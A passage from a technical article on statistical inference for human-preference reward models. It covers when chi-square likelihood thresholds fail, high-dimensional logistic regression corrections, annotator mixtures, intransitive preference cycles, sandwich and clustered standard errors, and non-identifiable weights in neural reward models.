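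The votes are evidence against Kim and Lee being equally reliable, with a deviance of 4.8. An analyst who still assumed equal reliability would pool the votes and report a reward difference of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.80. That interval is narrower than the one from either person's votes alone, but it excludes the best estimates in both Kim's units (0.20) and Lee's units (0.85).

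## When the usual confidence threshold is wrong

The chi-square approximation behind the threshold of 3.84 rests on a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. According to the theorem, the approximation becomes exact as the data grow, provided that certain regularity conditions hold. Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods*, list five necessary conditions for physicists, who use the same method to look for new particles:

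1. There are enough data.
2. The true parameter values lie inside their permitted range, away from its edges.
3. Different parameter values give different models.
4. One hypothesis is a special case of the other.
5. The model is correct.

A profile always meets the fourth condition, because fixing one quantity gives a special case of the full model. The fifth fails when people do not choose as the model assumes or when one person's answers are related, and these problems need other remedies. Preference models often violate the first three conditions as well. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) also includes the requirement that the number of parameters stay fixed as the data grow, which matters for reward models.

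Six votes on a single pair are too few for the first condition. If 72% of people prefer A, the true reward difference is 0.94, and the 3.84 interval misses it in 19.5% of surveys. If 83% prefer A, the interval misses the true difference in fewer than 1%. The error rate jumps because only seven results are possible, and each falls either inside or outside the threshold. More votes reduce these jumps but do not fix the other failures.

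### Many features

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 random yes-or-no outcomes and 1,200 features unrelated to them. They fitted a logistic regression and tested whether each weight was zero. Over 400 repetitions (480,000 tests), the usual 5% test rejected the true value of zero 11.1% of the time. The 0.1% test rejected it 0.75% of the time, more than seven times the intended rate.

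The deviance still followed the shape of a chi-square distribution but was about 1.5 times too large, so the correct 95% threshold is about 5.8 instead of 3.84. Sur and colleagues prove that this factor depends only on the ratio of features to observations if no feature has an effect and the features are normally distributed. The corrected test remained accurate when they repeated the simulation with 200 observations and 60 features.

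The extra variation comes from estimation errors in the other 1,199 weights, which classical theory treats as negligible but which together add substantial noise. Sur and colleagues show that the deviance remains almost exactly a parabola in the estimated weight, with the curvature that the Hessian gives at the best fit. The profile and Hessian intervals therefore agree even though both are too narrow, so comparing them does not reveal the problem.

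An older remedy, the Bartlett correction, divides the deviance by an estimate of its average value. With 1,200 features and 4,000 observations, that estimate is roughly 1 + 1,200/4,000, or 1.3, which is too small, so the corrected test still rejected 7.0% of the time. But the same formula gives a useful estimate of the problem when there are few features and their effects are weak. For the sycophancy regression, with 23 features and 15,000 comparisons, it gives a factor of 1.0015, so the number of features is no reason to change the threshold.

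The usual threshold is even less accurate when some features have real effects. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations and 800 features. The effects gave the true log-odds a variance of 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 1% and 99%. For features with no effect, the estimated weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted from the Fisher information. The usual 5% test rejected a true zero 10.8% of the time.

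The nonzero weights were also about 1.5 times too large on average, which is enough to turn a true probability of 73% into a prediction of about 82%. Because the same factor applies to all of them, the ratio of two precisely estimated weights is safer to interpret than the size of either.

| Observations per feature | Variance of the true log-odds | Average inflation of weights | Inflation of deviance | Corrected 95% threshold |
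|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0 | none | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 4.5 |

The 10.8% rejection rate implies the deviance factor in the second row. With ten observations per feature (the last row), which textbooks often treat as safe, the usual 5% test would reject a true zero about 7% of the time.

The number of parameters can also grow with the survey, for example when each new annotator gets a separate reliability parameter. Brazzale and Mameli recall a classic example from Neyman and Scott in 1948. Suppose someone measures each of many objects twice, with the same error variance throughout, and estimates a separate mean for each object. As the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the error variance approaches half its true value, because each mean is still estimated from only two measurements. Recruiting more annotators may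 likewise fail to help if each makes only a few choices.

### How many comparisons a linear head needs

With too many features, there is no finite best fit to build an interval around. If the features have no effect, the data are almost certain to be separated once there is more than one feature for every two observations. This follows from work by Thomas Cover in the 1960s. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the result to features that do affect the outcome. In large samples, a finite best fit exists if

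number of features / number of observations < min over t of E[(max(0, tV − Z))²]

and does not exist if the ratio is above this limit. Here Z is a standard normal variable. V is the true reward difference divided by its standard deviation, with its sign reversed whenever the person chose the option with the lower reward. If there is no signal, V is also standard normal, the minimum is at t = 0, and the limit is one half. If choices follow the rewards closely, V is nearly always positive. A large negative t then makes tV − Z negative most of the time, so the limit falls towards zero.

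Clearer preferences require more comparisons because consistent choices are easier to separate. The table applies the formula to a linear head on fixed network features, with the widths of LLaMA 7B (4,096 inputs) and GPT-3 (12,288). The second column is the share of choices that someone who knew the true rewards could predict.

| Variance of the true reward difference | Predictable choices | Comparisons per feature for a finite best fit | With 4,096 features | With 12,288 features |
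|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 8,200 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 | 9,300 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 79% | 3.1 | 12,600 | 38,000 |

These numbers are the minimums needed to get any estimate without a penalty. In the last row, with 41,000 comparisons for the smaller head, the weights would still be about 17% too large and the threshold would need to be 4.5. A developer with 5,000 comparisons in a specialized field can train such a head only by using a penalty or stopping early, and then cannot use the ordinary profile to interpret its weights.

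One-sided labels lower the limit too. If 90% of the labels are the same for reasons unrelated to the features, the limit on the ratio of features to comparisons is 0.255, or almost four comparisons per feature. This could happen in preference data if annotators nearly always chose the answer on the left and the model included a term for position. In simulations with 4,000 observations, Candès and Sur always found a finite best fit when the ratio was below 0.24 and never found one when it was above 0.28.

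The corrections depend on the signal strength (the standard deviation of the true log-odds), which an analyst does not know. Sur and Candès estimate it by testing progressively smaller random subsets of the data for separation and noting the size at which separation sets in. Stronger signals cause separation in larger subsets, so the signal strength can be estimated from this size. Solving three equations then gives the inflation of the weights (α), a measure of their spread (σ) and the factor for the deviance.

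Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extend the method to correlated features. Their 95% interval for a weight is

(estimate ± 1.96 × σ / (τ√n)) / α

where n is the number of observations and τ is the standard deviation of the feature once the others are known. Collinearity makes τ small and the interval wide, but it does not change α, σ or the factor for the deviance if the signal strength stays the same. With 4,000 observations, 800 correlated features and an estimated signal strength, these intervals contained the true weight 94.8% of the time. The corrected likelihood-ratio test rejected a true zero 5.2% of the time, against 10.8% for the usual one.

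### Features that are not Gaussian

The exact factors assume that features are jointly normal, but stated features and network activations may not be. In simulations, the corrections also worked for some non-normal features. When Sur and colleagues replaced the normal features with independent values of 1 and −1, the corrected 5% test rejected 5.02% of the time. Zhao and colleagues used features modelled on genetic data, which take the values 0, 1 and 2 and are correlated with their neighbours. The corrected tests and intervals remained accurate with 5,000 observations and 1,454 features.

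The number of observations needed for a finite best fit depends on how the features are distributed. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, prove that with Gaussian features and a strong signal, this number is proportional to the number of features times the signal strength. With other features, it can grow exponentially with the signal strength, even if they rarely take extreme values. For features that are always 1 or −1, it depends on how the signal is spread across the weights.

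Suppose a single feature has a weight of 8 and the others have no effect. The signal strength is 8 whether the feature's difference between two answers is always 1 or −1, or is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the first case, people go against the feature only once in about 3,000 choices, so a survey of 2,000 choices has about an even chance of containing no such choice. If it contains none, the data are separated however few features there are. In the second case, the difference is often close to zero, and people go against the feature about 7% of the time.

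A linear head whose signal is spread over thousands of activations is probably closer to the Gaussian case than a survey with one decisive yes-or-no feature. Sparse autoencoder features are riskier, since each is zero for most answers. The theory also treats the features as given, so it does not apply if the developer trained the underlying network on the same comparisons, which makes the features depend on the choices.

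### Parameters that cannot be negative

Many models restrict an annotator's reliability to zero or above. Suppose Kim answers 100 equally difficult screening questions, each with a known better option, and we fit such a model to the answers. If Kim is guessing, the number of correct answers is as likely to be below 50 as above it. If it is below 50, the best permitted fit is a reliability of exactly zero, so the deviance of guessing is zero. If it is above 50, the restriction has no effect and the deviance behaves as usual.

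In large samples, the deviance is therefore zero half the time and follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom the other half. Herman Chernoff derived this half-and-half mixture in 1954, and Steven Self and Kung-Yee Liang extended the theory to many other boundary problems in 1987. The 5% threshold c satisfies

½ × P(chi-square > c) = 0.05

which gives c = 2.71. If Kim gets 59 questions right, the deviance of guessing is 3.26. This is below 3.84 but above 2.71, so the answers are evidence at the 5% level that Kim is not guessing. An exact binomial calculation agrees, since a guesser would get 59 or more right only 4.4% of the time.

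The lower threshold applies only at the boundary, where the true reliability is zero. The usual 3.84 is right for reliabilities far above zero, and the correct threshold changes gradually in between. Algeri and colleagues suggest using simulation to find out which case applies. Using 3.84 throughout is cautious for a single parameter, because it rejects a true reliability of zero only about 2.5% of the time.

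If two annotators answer separate sets of questions and both are guessing, the joint deviance follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions with zero, one and two degrees of freedom, weighted ¼, ½ and ¼. The threshold for rejecting the claim that both are guessing is then 4.23, instead of the usual 5.99 for two parameters. The weights change when the two estimates are correlated or when parameters other than the one being tested lie on a boundary. Brazzale and Mameli report that ignoring these other boundary parameters can make a test reject too often. The usual threshold is therefore conservative when testing one parameter, but may not be in a model with many reliabilities, several of which may be zero.

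The half-and-half mixture can appear even when a parameter may take any value. One case is the earlier example with a reward difference of θ², if the true difference is zero and the Fisher information is therefore zero. According to a result by Rotnitzky and colleagues that Brazzale and Mameli describe, the limit depends on the order of the first derivative of the log-likelihood that does not vanish. If the order is odd, the usual chi-square limit holds. Here the order is two, which gives the half-and-half mixture because θ² cannot be negative.

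### One group of annotators or two

An average reward can hide a disagreement. If half the annotators like long answers and half dislike them, a single length weight will be close to zero. An analyst may therefore fit a mixture, in which a share π of annotators has reward weights w₂ and the rest have w₁:

P(one annotator's choices) = (1 − π) × P(choices given w₁) + π × P(choices given w₂)

Each annotator must make several choices for this to work well. If each person votes once on the same pair, a 50% split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups have strong opposite views.

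Now suppose there is really only one group. The mixture can represent this in three ways: the share π is 0 and w₂ can be anything, π is 1 and w₁ can be anything, or w₁ and w₂ are equal and π can be anything. The true model then corresponds to a set of connected curves or surfaces in parameter space instead of a point, so there is no single true value for the estimates to converge to.

The Fisher information is singular on all of them. With one feature and w₁ = w₂, changing π has no effect on the choice probabilities. Raising w₁ by π × t and lowering w₂ by (1 − π) × t keeps the average weight the same, so to first order it doesn't change the choice probabilities either. Two of the three directions therefore have zero curvature, and only the average weight is locally determined.

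The likelihood does change farther along the second of these directions, because two groups with different weights make choices that are more consistent within each person, but the change is tiny when the gap between the weights is small. Suppose 100 annotators each make ten choices between a long and a short answer, and two equal groups have length weights of 0.2 and −0.2. This difference raises the expected deviance of the one-group model by only about 0.4. With weights of 0.4 and −0.4, it rises by about 7. The evidence grows with the fourth power of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about 16 times as many annotators, compared with four times as many for an ordinary weight half as large.

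Even when there are two groups, the settings (π, w₁, w₂) and (1 − π, w₂, w₁) give every set of choices the same probability, because they differ only in which group is called group 1. This is known as label switching. If the groups' weights are 1 and −1, the profile of w₁ has one minimum near 1 and another near −1, and the 95% set can be two separate intervals. The analyst can define group 1 as the one that likes length more, which removes the duplicate solution but adds a boundary at w₁ = w₂.

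### Why no standard threshold works for the number of groups

For any fixed value of w₂, testing whether π is zero is an ordinary boundary problem with a threshold of 2.71. But the fitting procedure searches over all values of w₂ and keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence for a second group. The reported deviance is therefore the largest of many correlated deviances, so it is more likely to exceed 2.71 by chance. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and encounter it when they search for a particle of unknown mass. Ghosh and Sen derived the limiting distribution for mixtures in 1985, and R. B. Davies studied tests of this type in 1987.

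Algeri and colleagues describe an approximation by Gross and Vitells that builds on this work. It adds to the probability for a single fixed value the expected number of times that the deviance would rise above the threshold as the unknown parameter moves across its range. Applied to the example with long and short answers, where the true model is that everyone is indifferent, the approximation gives these thresholds for rejecting a single group:

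| Choices per annotator | 95% threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 6.1 |

The mixture has two more parameters than the one-group model, so an analyst who applied Wilks' theorem mechanically would use a threshold of 5.99 in every row. With two choices per annotator, the data can show only whether people agree with themselves more often than chance would predict, so searching over w₂ doesn't improve the fit. With 20 choices, a small group with extreme views looks quite different from a large group with mild ones, so the search can improve the fit more.

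John Hartigan showed in 1985 that the deviance for mixtures of normal distributions can grow indefinitely with the sample size unless the analyst restricts how far apart the groups may be. This affects ratings on a continuous scale more directly than pairwise choices. Allowing a wider range of distances between groups gives the search more chances to find a spurious group, so an analyst who reports a second group of raters should also report the range searched.

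### Simulating the threshold

The general remedy is to replace the chi-square distribution with a simulated one. For each held value c on the profile:

1. Refit the other parameters with the quantity held at c.
2. Simulate many surveys from that fitted model, with the same pairs and the same number of choices per annotator.
3. In each simulated survey, compute the deviance of c, which takes one fit with the quantity held and one with it free.
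4. Use the 95th percentile of these deviances as the threshold at c.

The interval contains every c whose observed deviance is at or below the threshold for that c. The six-vote example has only seven possible results, so they can be listed without simulation. At a true difference of 0.94, the threshold is 3.94 instead of 3.84. This small increase brings the unanimous vote for A within the threshold and cuts the error rate from 19.5% to under 1%. With so few possible results, no threshold gives an error rate of exactly 5%.

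The method requires many fits. A profile with 20 held values and 1,000 simulated surveys at each takes 40,000 fits, which is about seven minutes at a hundredth of a second per fit but more than four and a half days at ten seconds per fit. Simulating only near the points where the observed profile might cross the threshold reduces the number of fits. For mixtures, the approximation by Gross and Vitells also saves time, because it uses simulations only to count crossings of a low threshold, which are common and so take fewer simulations to count than rare large deviances.

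Simulation works best when the null hypothesis has no unknown parameters, because the simulated data can then come directly from the true null distribution. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) deals with such a hypothesis, which lies on a boundary and leaves another parameter undefined. Simulation works nearly as well for testing one group of annotators against two, because the one-group model is an ordinary regression whose fitted weights are close to the true ones when there are few features and plenty of choices.

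Simulating from the best fit can fail when one of the refitted parameters lies on a boundary. Suppose an analyst profiles a weight in the two-group model and the second group does not exist. The estimated share will be zero in some surveys and slightly positive in others, and when it is positive, the analyst will simulate data that include the nonexistent group. Collecting more data does not solve this, because the sampling error shrinks along with the estimated share, so the share can remain just as large relative to its error. Donald Andrews proved in 2000 that simulation from the best fit can be inconsistent in such cases. Algeri and colleagues recommend simulating from estimators designed for boundaries, which could mean setting a very small share to exactly zero.

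A model with many features causes a different problem, because the best fit exaggerates the signal. In Sur and Candès's example with 800 features, the variance of the true log-odds was 5, but the fitted weights imply about 16 for new observations. Choices in surveys simulated from these weights would be much more decisive than those in the real survey, and the resulting threshold would probably be too high. The analyst should first shrink the weights until their signal strength matches the estimate from the separation boundary.

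## When people's choices do not fit the model

A corrected threshold makes an interval reliable only for the quantity that the fit estimates, and that quantity may not describe anyone if people do not choose as the model assumes. Suppose 60% of people have a length weight of 2 and the other 40% have a weight of −2. If 10,000 people each choose once between a long and a short answer, about 57.6% pick the long one. Fitting a single weight to all of them gives 0.31, and the Hessian and the profile both give a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.35. More choices would narrow the interval, although nobody has a weight near it. The model reproduces the observed share of long answers exactly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem.

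### What a wrong model estimates

With unlimited data, the fit settles on the parameter values that maximize the average log-likelihood:

Σ (share of comparisons on this pair) × [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here q is the true share of people who choose the first option in a pair, and p is the share the model predicts. Statisticians call the best-fitting parameter values the pseudo-true parameter (the usual reference is White, 1982). If the model can match q on every pair, the mix of pairs does not affect these values. Otherwise, common pairs affect them more than rare ones. In the example, if the two answers differed by two units of length instead of one, 59.6% of people would choose the longer one and the fitted weight per unit would fall from 0.31 to 0.20. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) therefore calls a quantity well specified only if it stays the same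 whatever mix of cases the analyst samples.

The compromise can even reverse a ranking. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but people notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the others. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, so the majority is right about every pair. Set C's reward to zero and write a and b for the other two. If the three pairs are equally common and ε is small, the best fit matches the total log-odds of each option:

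A: (a − b) + a = ε + ε

B: (b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, which puts B above A. B's large win over C raises its total by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

The same thing happens at realistic sizes. With ε = 0.4, the exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B 1.11.

| Pair | People who choose the first option | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
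| A and C | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B and C | 88.1% | 75.2% |

With 10,000 votes on each pair, B's estimated reward is 0.12 higher than A's, with a standard error of 0.017. Both checks would give a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.16 and confirm that B is better, even though 60% of people choose A over B.

The result depends on the survey's design. If people compare A with B w times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A's fitted lead for small ε is

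ε × (w − 2) / (w + 0.5)

A therefore comes first only if its comparison with B is more than twice as common as each of the others.

### The cycle test

Whether any set of rewards can reproduce the true choice probabilities is a question of algebra. Going round a loop of options, the log-odds must add up to zero:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

If rewards a, b and c fit the log-odds, the sum around the loop is (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, an analyst can find each option's reward by adding up the log-odds along any path from it to a reference option, because all paths give the same total. In the example, the loop sums to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no rewards fit.

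Real votes are noisy, so the sum will rarely be exactly zero. For the three kidney patients with 100 votes per pair, it is 0.53 + 0.32 − 0.94 = −0.09, with a standard error of 0.37. This is consistent with the model, but 100 votes per pair are too few to detect a moderate cycle.

Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recall a classic case in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. A third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds around the loop sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08, and the best fit gives all three options the same reward. With 1,000 votes per pair, the standard error of each reward difference is only 0.05, so the analyst would report near-certain indifference even though everyone has a strict ranking.

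Xiao and colleagues propose correcting reversed rankings, when several people label each pair, by replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. An option that beats every other by majority then ranks first, as A would in the example above. But A would also win all of its recorded comparisons, which separates the data and makes its estimated lead infinite. The method can therefore correct a ranking, but it discards the information needed to interpret the size of a reward. Xiao and colleagues also show that ordinary fitting finds such a winner when each pair has only one label, but then the "majority" on each pair is one person, who may disagree with most others.

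*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* looked for cycles in real data, starting from 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 64 chatbots. It dropped ties, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes and took the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. It split the log-odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by votes. In 2,000 simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and a share of at least 4.2% had a probability of 0.008.

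The evidence for cycles is fairly strong but not conclusive. The probability rises to 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side, and the excess is no longer significant if rarely compared pairs are also included. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take more attention, but the evidence from those prompts alone was weak (p = 0.088). Pooling different people and prompts could also have produced the cycles, so they do not show that attention is the cause.

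The misfit is small. After subtracting sampling noise, the paper estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This corresponds approximately to a typical error of 0.09 in the log-odds, or two percentage points for an evenly matched pair. An error this size matters little when ranking chatbots, except between those with very close scores.

Choices can pass the cycle test even when the fitted rewards reflect more than value. If people favour concise answers by habit, and each option's conciseness adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, every loop still sums to zero. The fitted reward is then the option's value plus the effect of the habit.

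### The sandwich covariance

The inverse Hessian gives the right standard errors only if the choices vary as much as the model predicts. The sandwich covariance, which goes back to work by Peter Huber in 1967 and White in 1982, uses the variation in the data instead:

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹, where J = Σ (y − p)² d dᵀ

As before, y is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and d is the list of feature differences. If the model is correct, (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), so J is about equal to H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹.

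For independent yes-or-no choices, the sandwich correction to the standard error is often tiny. Misfit changes the average of (y − p)² by (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is close to zero when the model predicts a near-even split. In the example with the reversed ranking, the standard error of B's lead rises only from 0.0170 to 0.0171. The interval still excludes the correct order because the correction changes the standard error but not the estimate. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, credit this objection to the statistician David Freedman, who pointed out in 2006 that robust standard errors do not make a meaningless target meaningful.

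Gao and Ding also prove that the sandwich estimator overestimates the standard error if the design fixes the feature values instead of sampling them. With exactly 10,000 votes on each pair, the true standard error of B's lead is 0.0165.

The profile needs a matching correction. The usual threshold assumes that the Hessian gives the right variance for the estimate. If the estimate actually varies more than that, the deviance at the target value is too large on average by the ratio of the two variances. The 95% threshold for one parameter becomes

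3.84 × (sandwich variance / Hessian variance)

*Models as Approximations I* (2014) defines this ratio separately for each coefficient and derives a test of whether it differs from 1. An analyst who switches to sandwich standard errors but keeps the 3.84 cutoff for the profile likelihood will get two intervals that disagree, because the cutoff still assumes the model is correct.

### Twenty-eight answers from each person

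The sandwich estimator makes a much larger difference if people answer more than once. The kidney survey's standard errors are calculated as if the 28 answers from each of the 289 respondents were independent. But across many pairs, someone who thinks age is irrelevant will choose older patients more often than the model predicts.

Clustering by person allows for this. The analyst first adds up (y − p)d over all 28 answers from one person, which gives a single vector s, and then computes

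J = Σ s sᵀ, over people

Multiplying out s sᵀ produces the same terms as before, plus a cross term for each pair of answers from the same person. These cross terms cancel on average if the answers are independent, but add up if a person's answers tend to depart from the average in the same direction. Alternatively, resampling people together with all their answers gives similar results in a survey of this size.

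The exact correction requires the individual answers, but a simple approximation shows how large it might be. Suppose the gap between two weights varies across people with a standard deviation of τ. The variance of the estimated gap is then roughly

usual variance + τ²/289

The second term is what would remain if each respondent answered enough questions to determine their own gap exactly. The approximation is best when people differ only moderately. However much they differ, clustering can multiply the variance by at most 28, and only if all 28 answers from each person shift the estimate by the same amount. The table applies this to Freedman's two claims about which attributes counted for more.

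| Variation between people (τ) | Drinking penalty minus cancer penalty | Age penalty minus drinking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent answers) | 0.68 to 0.90 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.92 | 0.27 to 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.63 to 0.95 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.54 to 1.05 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
| Upper limit for clustering | 0.20 to 1.38 | −0.16 to 0.94 |

The claim that drinking counted for more than cancer holds in every row, and the claim that age counted for more than drinking fails only in the last row, which is far more extreme than a real survey is likely to be. The published intervals would be too narrow, but probably not by enough to overturn either claim. For τ = 1, the profile threshold for the gap between drinking and cancer would be 7.9 instead of 3.84.

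The right cluster depends on what the answers have in common. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, clusters the errors of its Bradley–Terry fit by pair. In the kidney survey, clustering by pair would miss the dependence between one person's answers to different pairs.

### Pooled weights and individual weights

Clustering widens the interval around the pooled weight, but the weight may still be hard to interpret because it is not the average of people's own weights. Suppose half of the respondents have an age weight of −1 and the other half −4, while everyone has a cancer weight of −1.25. The average age weight is −2.5, twice the cancer weight. When two patients differ only in age, the first half choose the older one 26.9% of the time and the second half 1.8%. Together they choose the older patient 14.3% of the time, which gives a pooled age weight of −1.79, only 1.4 times the cancer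 weight.

Pooling people's choices shrinks a weight more when people disagree more about it. The ratio of two pooled weights can therefore be misleading even if it is precisely determined.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reanalysed the survey to allow for such differences. Instead of fitting each person separately, the study assumes that people's three weights follow a joint normal distribution and estimates its mean and covariance. The likelihood for one respondent is

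average over possible weights of [product of the probabilities of that person's 28 choices]

Keeping the 28 choices together inside the average makes it possible to estimate how much people differ, and also accounts for the dependence that clustering corrects for.

Freedman then simulated a kidney exchange. For each new patient–donor pair, the program drew a set of weights from the fitted distribution and used it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Across 50 five-year runs, the median of the average rank was 3.24 out of 8, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. Some of this advantage is built in, because the simulation used the sampled preferences both to match patients and to judge the matches. The comparison still shows that pooling hides some disagreement, since the pooled scores always put the young, healthy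 light drinker first, although some respondents did not.

A normal distribution of weights would fit poorly if people fell into two opposed groups, and a mixture would be more suitable. Freedman's model also treats any difference in how reliably people choose as a difference in their values.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume instead that all annotators have the same reward function and differ only in reliability, which depends on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with chatbots. They fix the coefficient of one characteristic, which sets the unit of reward. The reward intervals widen because reliability is also unknown, just as the interval for the age weight in the kidney survey widened once the other weights could vary.

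The method was applied to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators. For one prompt, two answers had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, which included zero, so the answers were called a tie. For another prompt, the estimated rewards were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval for the difference, from 0.384 to 2.708, excluded zero.

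Two features of the calculation make these intervals hard to trust. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although there are about 28 per annotator, as in the kidney survey. This is especially serious for the reliability coefficients, because an annotator's age is the same in every comparison. The published interval for ages 55 to 64, from 0.277 to 0.289, is probably far too narrow. The calculation also adds the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent, but both rewards use the same estimated weights. If the answers have similar features, most of the error cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the interval can be much too wide.

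Because the model uses one reward for everyone, someone who consistently wants something different from the majority will appear unreliable. The higher estimated reliability of older annotators may mean that they choose more carefully, or that their tastes are closer to the fitted reward.

### When an approximation is worth interpreting

It can be argued that misspecification alone is no reason to reject a fitted reward, because every model is wrong. Buja and colleagues accept that premise and ask separately what quantity the fit estimates and whether that quantity is worth knowing. Whether it is worth knowing depends on the purpose of the fit. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) likewise recommends treating every model as a best approximation and using sandwich or bootstrap standard errors.

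Prediction requires the least of the model. For the same population and the same mix of pairs, the pseudo-true parameter gives the best average log-likelihood that the model can achieve, and held-out votes show whether that is good enough. Sun and colleagues point out that a chatbot ranking needs only estimated scores, because its purpose is to evaluate a fixed set of contestants. But a score summarizes votes and does not isolate ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, adjusts its scores for length and formatting and still warns that the result "should not be read as pure skill".

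Interpreting a weight as a priority requires more stability. Buja and colleagues suggest refitting the model with extra emphasis on different parts of the data and plotting how the coefficient changes. In their data on homelessness in Los Angeles, one coefficient was negative for low values of its variable and positive for high values, so its overall value described neither range. The separate scores in the kidney survey allow a similar check because each attribute has four penalties, one for each combination of the other two attributes.

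| Attribute | Range of the four penalties | Penalty in the three-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Being 70 | 2.21 to 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Heavy drinking | 1.82 to 2.27 | 2.03 |
| Cancer in remission | 1.06 to 1.44 | 1.23 |

The smallest penalty for drinking is larger than the largest penalty for cancer, so drinking would still have the larger penalty if the survey had used a different mix of these single-attribute comparisons. The claim that age counts for twice as much as cancer is much less robust, since the ratio could be from about 1.5 to 2.5. The ranges for age and drinking overlap slightly, but the separate scores favour the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker by about 0.4, whether both are healthy or both have had cancer.

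These penalties still describe the group's votes. To say what individuals value, an analyst needs to know how each person answered across several pairs. The light drinker with cancer received 201 votes over the healthy heavy drinker at age 30 and 199 at age 70. Anywhere from 111 to 199 people could have made that choice both times, so the votes do not establish that a majority consistently put drinking ahead of cancer.

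## Neural reward models: profile the outputs, not the weights

Unlike the weights in the kidney survey, a single weight in a neural network usually doesn't describe an attribute that researchers chose. It can also often change along with other weights without altering any reward. Profile likelihood and Hessian checks are therefore more useful for a network's outputs, such as the reward difference between two answers to the same prompt.

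### Why single weights fail

Preference data cannot uniquely determine the weights of a neural reward model. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so a layer of 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ equivalent orderings. These are separate copies of the same solution, and the Hessian at one copy does not reveal the others.

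Other weight changes that leave the outputs the same are continuous. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias therefore doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same holds for any positive factor, so each unit adds a flat direction to the likelihood.

Low-rank adapters add many more. To fine-tune a large model cheaply, developers often keep a weight matrix W fixed and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it, giving W + BA. For any invertible matrix M,

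(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

*RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates for reward models, uses rank-16 adapters. M is then a 16 × 16 matrix, so each adapted weight matrix adds 256 flat directions.

In the smallest case, A and B are single numbers, a and b. Suppose W is zero and the product ab is the reward difference in the earlier vote of 50 to 10. Any a and b whose product is 1.61 give the best fit.

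| a | b | Curvature for a with b fixed | Eigenvalues of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 1.27 | 13.4 | 0 and 27 |
| 1.61 | 1 | 8.3 | 0 and 30 |
| 16.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 and 2,160 |

All three rows predict the same votes. The profile deviance for a is zero everywhere except at a = 0, where no value of b can compensate and it jumps to 29.1. The 95% interval for the product ab is still 0.97 to 2.35. Annotator reliability and reward size trade off in the same way, but an outside measurement can separate them. No such measurement can separate a and b, because neither corresponds to anything outside the network.

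### Curvature in a trained network

Even without these symmetries, a large reward model has more parameters than its data can constrain. Each comparison adds one outer product to the Fisher information matrix, so its rank cannot exceed the number of comparisons. If training adjusts 600 million parameters using 62,000 comparisons, at least 99.98% of the directions have zero Fisher curvature.

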